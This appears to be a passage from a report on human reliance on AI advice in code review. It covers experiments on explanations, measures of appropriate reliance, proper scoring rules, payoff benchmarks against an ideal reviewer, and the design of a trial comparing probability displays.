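Later researchers included wrong advice in their experiments. Cao and colleagues cite several in which explanations made people more likely to follow the wrong advice. In another, showing any accuracy figure for the AI made people rely on it more, even when the figure was 50% on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing.

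*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But the experiment detected no difference in how explanations affected the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice. People could make gains of this size by accepting more advice without judging it. If an AI is right three times in four, following an extra 5% of its advice at random adds 2.5 points of accuracy. The estimated difference between right and wrong advice is imprecise, so explanations may have helped people tell them apart a little.

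An AI's recommendations helped people evaluating innovations make better decisions, according to a trade-press report, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Adding a written explanation did not improve the results further, but it made the evaluators more likely to follow the AI, even when it was wrong.

Explanations don't always have even this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. All three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, averaging 5.7 or 5.8 out of 7. People were more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong, by roughly 0.1 points on average. The AI's stated certainty made a larger difference, about 0.25 points, which is a reason to check the AI's calibration before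 displaying its confidence.

Comparisons between formats have rarely shown one to be clearly best. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in a visual reasoning task, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and the formats that added information did not differ significantly. Displaying the predicted probabilities gave the highest accuracy and the most recovered errors, but these differences could be due to chance.

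Other designers try to make people less likely to accept the AI's advice. The experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the advice and showing it only in some cases made people follow wrong advice less often, but also disregard right advice more often. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that asking people for a first decision before showing the AI's suggestion reduces overreliance. The two findings are compatible because Kokje's team also withheld some of the advice, so people couldn't follow it.

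The most recent pooled estimate comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given advice with explanations would outperform one given advice alone about 52.5% of the time.

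Even that estimate may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Haag's figures cover explanations in general, including lists of influential inputs and similar past cases, so a good display of a probability update could do better than the average.

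### Counting switches

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Attempts to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and argue that questionnaires about trust can't show whether people rely on the right advice. A reviewer may distrust a monitor but still follow it because the queue is long.

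In the usual experiment, people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. This rate is the same as the agreement column in the table of 100 disagreements and has the same weakness.

Splitting the switch rate into two measures fixes this. Von Felten and colleagues use a pair proposed by Schemmer and others. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. The blind follower who accepts 80% of the advice scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second, while the discerning reviewer in the last row scores 70% on both.

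Neither measure covers cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an observer can't tell whether the advice had any influence. A display might make reviewers surer of a mistake they share with the AI, and these measures wouldn't detect it.

When people answer with a probability, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, one of several formulas listed by Campagner et al. (2026):

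weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

A reviewer who starts at 5%, sees the monitor's 15% and settles on 10% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The formula works when the reviewer should end up between the two figures, but Bayes' rule often requires a move beyond both. In the earlier example of the missing input check, the reviewer and the monitor each gave 15.4% based on unrelated evidence, and the correct combined probability was 77%. The formula can't produce a weight in that case because it divides by the difference between their two figures, which is zero.

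### Scoring a probability

Researchers can check whether a reviewer's final probabilities are calibrated, but this takes many answers, and a reviewer who says 1% for every change can still pass.

A scoring rule, which gives points or penalties according to the stated probability and the outcome, also rewards people for telling cases apart. The rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, described earlier for language models, is proper. If the true probability is *p* and the reviewer answers *r*, the expected penalty is:

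p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when the answer r equals the probability p, because the squared difference is zero only then and the last term doesn't depend on r. For a flagged change with a 15.4% chance of being faulty, the expected penalty is 0.130 for answering 15.4%, 0.151 for answering 1% and 0.687 for answering 90%.

If the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome, without squaring, reviewers can do better by misreporting what they believe. When a flag has probability p of being right and the reviewer answers r, the expected penalty is p + r × (1 − 2p), which is lowest at r = 0 whenever p is below one half. A reviewer who is paid by this rule and knows that a flag has a 15% chance of being right should therefore answer 0%. An experimenter could mistake that answer for a failure to understand the display.

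Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) set out standards for experiments on human decisions in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, an earlier version of which circulated in 2024 as *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They recommend proper scoring rules for experiments that ask people for their beliefs, partly because researchers can reuse honest probabilities to work out how people would have fared under other payoffs.

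That step is important for code review because the Brier score can rank mistakes in the wrong order. It gives an estimate of 1% a small penalty and an estimate of 90% a huge one. But if reviewers can only investigate a change or let it through, and the break-even point is 5%, a reviewer who believes 90% correctly investigates, while one who believes 1% wrongly lets the change through.

### Payoff against an ideal reviewer

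Accuracy has a similar defect when faults are rare. If 1% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves every change is right 99% of the time but catches no faults. Measuring the hours saved avoids this problem. The table is for the monitor with two warning levels and uses the same figures as before, one hour for each investigation and twenty for each missed fault.

| What the reviewer investigates, out of 585 warnings | Share of warnings acted on | Faults found | Net hours saved | Share of the best attainable |
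|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A random half | 50% | 45 | about 608 | 50% |
| Only the 110 high-level warnings | 19% | 60 | 1,090 | 90% |
| Everything | 100% | 90 | 1,215 | 100% |

The reviewer who acts on 19% of the warnings saves far more time than the one who acts on half of them.

The benchmark is the 1,215 hours that an ideal Bayesian reviewer would save by reading the display perfectly, updating correctly and always taking the better option. Someone who already knew where all 100 faults were would save 1,900 hours, but no display of these warnings could help a reviewer save that many. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely compared participants with the best attainable result. Many effectively compared them with perfect accuracy, which even an ideal participant could not have reached.

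A reviewer can fall short of the benchmark in four ways, according to Hullman and colleagues:

- The reviewer starts from the wrong prior, for example by assuming that 10% of changes are faulty when 1% are.
- The reviewer misreads the display, perhaps by misjudging the length of a bar.
- The reviewer reads it correctly but updates badly, as in base-rate neglect.
- The reviewer reaches the right probability but chooses badly, such as letting a change through at 15% when the break-even point is 5%.

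Reviewers who start from a wrong prior, update incorrectly, or misjudge what probability justifies action need different remedies. Showing the base rate helps with a wrong prior, and showing the posterior removes the need to update. Neither helps a reviewer who doesn't know that a 15% probability is high enough to justify an hour's work. By asking reviewers for both a probability and a decision, an experimenter can at least separate this last error from the other two.

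### Could participants have known better?

All these measures assume that participants had enough information to find the best answer. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers often don't provide it but still describe the participants as biased.

They describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate overall and see its "confidence" for each flight. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or decline one that is on time. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure is a probability of. People who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

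Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the chance of a delay from this information. Following the AI might have been the best decision available even on a flight where it was wrong. So although the experiment can show that explanations changed what people did, and even that they lowered accuracy, it can't show that the participants used their information badly.

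Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to find out how common the problem is. Thirty-nine of them used tasks with right answers and some uncertainty, and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, three of them in only some conditions. Another four didn't report enough detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions.

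In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a blog post about this work, Hullman says that we can learn little from many experiments used to rank interfaces or explanation methods because their tasks are too loosely defined. Her sample ends in 2021, so some newer studies may have done better.

Real reviewers often lack this information too. The security findings described at the start of this report come without a base rate, and few employers tell reviewers how much harm a missed fault does. An experimenter might reasonably leave both out to make the task realistic.

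Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving a gap in the instructions doesn't recreate a real job. Reviewers at work have their own goals and know the codebase from experience, while participants in a laboratory have to guess what the experimenter wants. In another example, participants see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and earn a bonus if their candidate wins. Some may assume that their vote affects the simulated result, though it doesn't. Differences between participants' choices then reflect how they understood the instructions, and researchers learn little about how citizens decide to vote.

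I find this convincing as an argument about blame, but a team can still study reviewers who lack a base rate. It could randomly give the base rate to half of its reviewers and measure the hours each group saves. Hullman and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind. If the uninformed group did worse, the team would learn that the display needs a base rate, which is more useful than learning that its reviewers are biased.

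### A fair trial of formats

Suppose a company wants to compare three ways of showing the same update: "15%", "1% before the warning, 15% after it", and "90 of the 585 changes flagged like this one were faulty". All three give the probability that the change is faulty after the warning, so an ideal reviewer with no other information would do equally well with each. Any difference in real reviewers' results would come from how they read the displays. A comparison group could learn the base rate, how often the monitor flags faulty changes and how often it flags sound ones, and then see only the flag.

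The participants should be professional code reviewers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices. The reviewers should be able to open the files, as they can at work, but their queue should be too long for them to investigate everything carefully.

The changes shown to participants need known outcomes and a range of displayed probabilities, such as 2%, 6%, 15% and 55%. About 55% of the changes marked 55% should be faulty. The set will then already include misleading cases, because nearly half of the changes marked 55% are sound and a few of those marked 2% are faulty. Adding more misleading cases would make the displayed probabilities false, and participants who noticed would be right to stop believing them.

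Before starting, every reviewer should read the penalties, which are one point for each investigation and twenty for each fault they let through. The company should use the same points to pay reviewers and judge their performance. It could also ask them for the probability that each change has a fault and reward those estimates separately, using the Brier score.

Asking participants for an estimate before they see the display makes it possible to count how often they change their answer, but Schoeffer and colleagues caution that people may stick to their first answer. Reviewers at work also usually see the warning right away. Researchers could therefore ask half of the participants for a first estimate and show the other half the display immediately.

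A few questions should test whether people can use the update as well as copy it, which Elsaesser's experiment left unclear. For instance, the company could tell participants that 5% of the changes to one module are faulty, then ask how likely a flagged change to that module is to be faulty. The correct answer is 49%. Participants who see only "15%" would need the general base rate to work this out, so the company would have to give it to them or judge that group against a lower benchmark.

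The trial would need about 1,900 people for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations, the average in Haag's meta-analysis. With 40 for each, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Letting every reviewer use all the formats on different changes, as in the INSITE trial, would reduce the number needed, but someone who had seen the base rate in one format would remember it in the next. In either design, the analysis has to account for the similarity between answers from the same person.

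The main result should be the hours saved as a share of the best attainable. The company should also report how often people followed right and wrong advice, the Brier score of their final probabilities, and the time they spent on each change. Finally, it should compare the reviewers with a simple program that selects every change above 5% for investigation. If reviewers do worse than this program with every format, the company could let software choose which changes to investigate and have the reviewers look for the faults.
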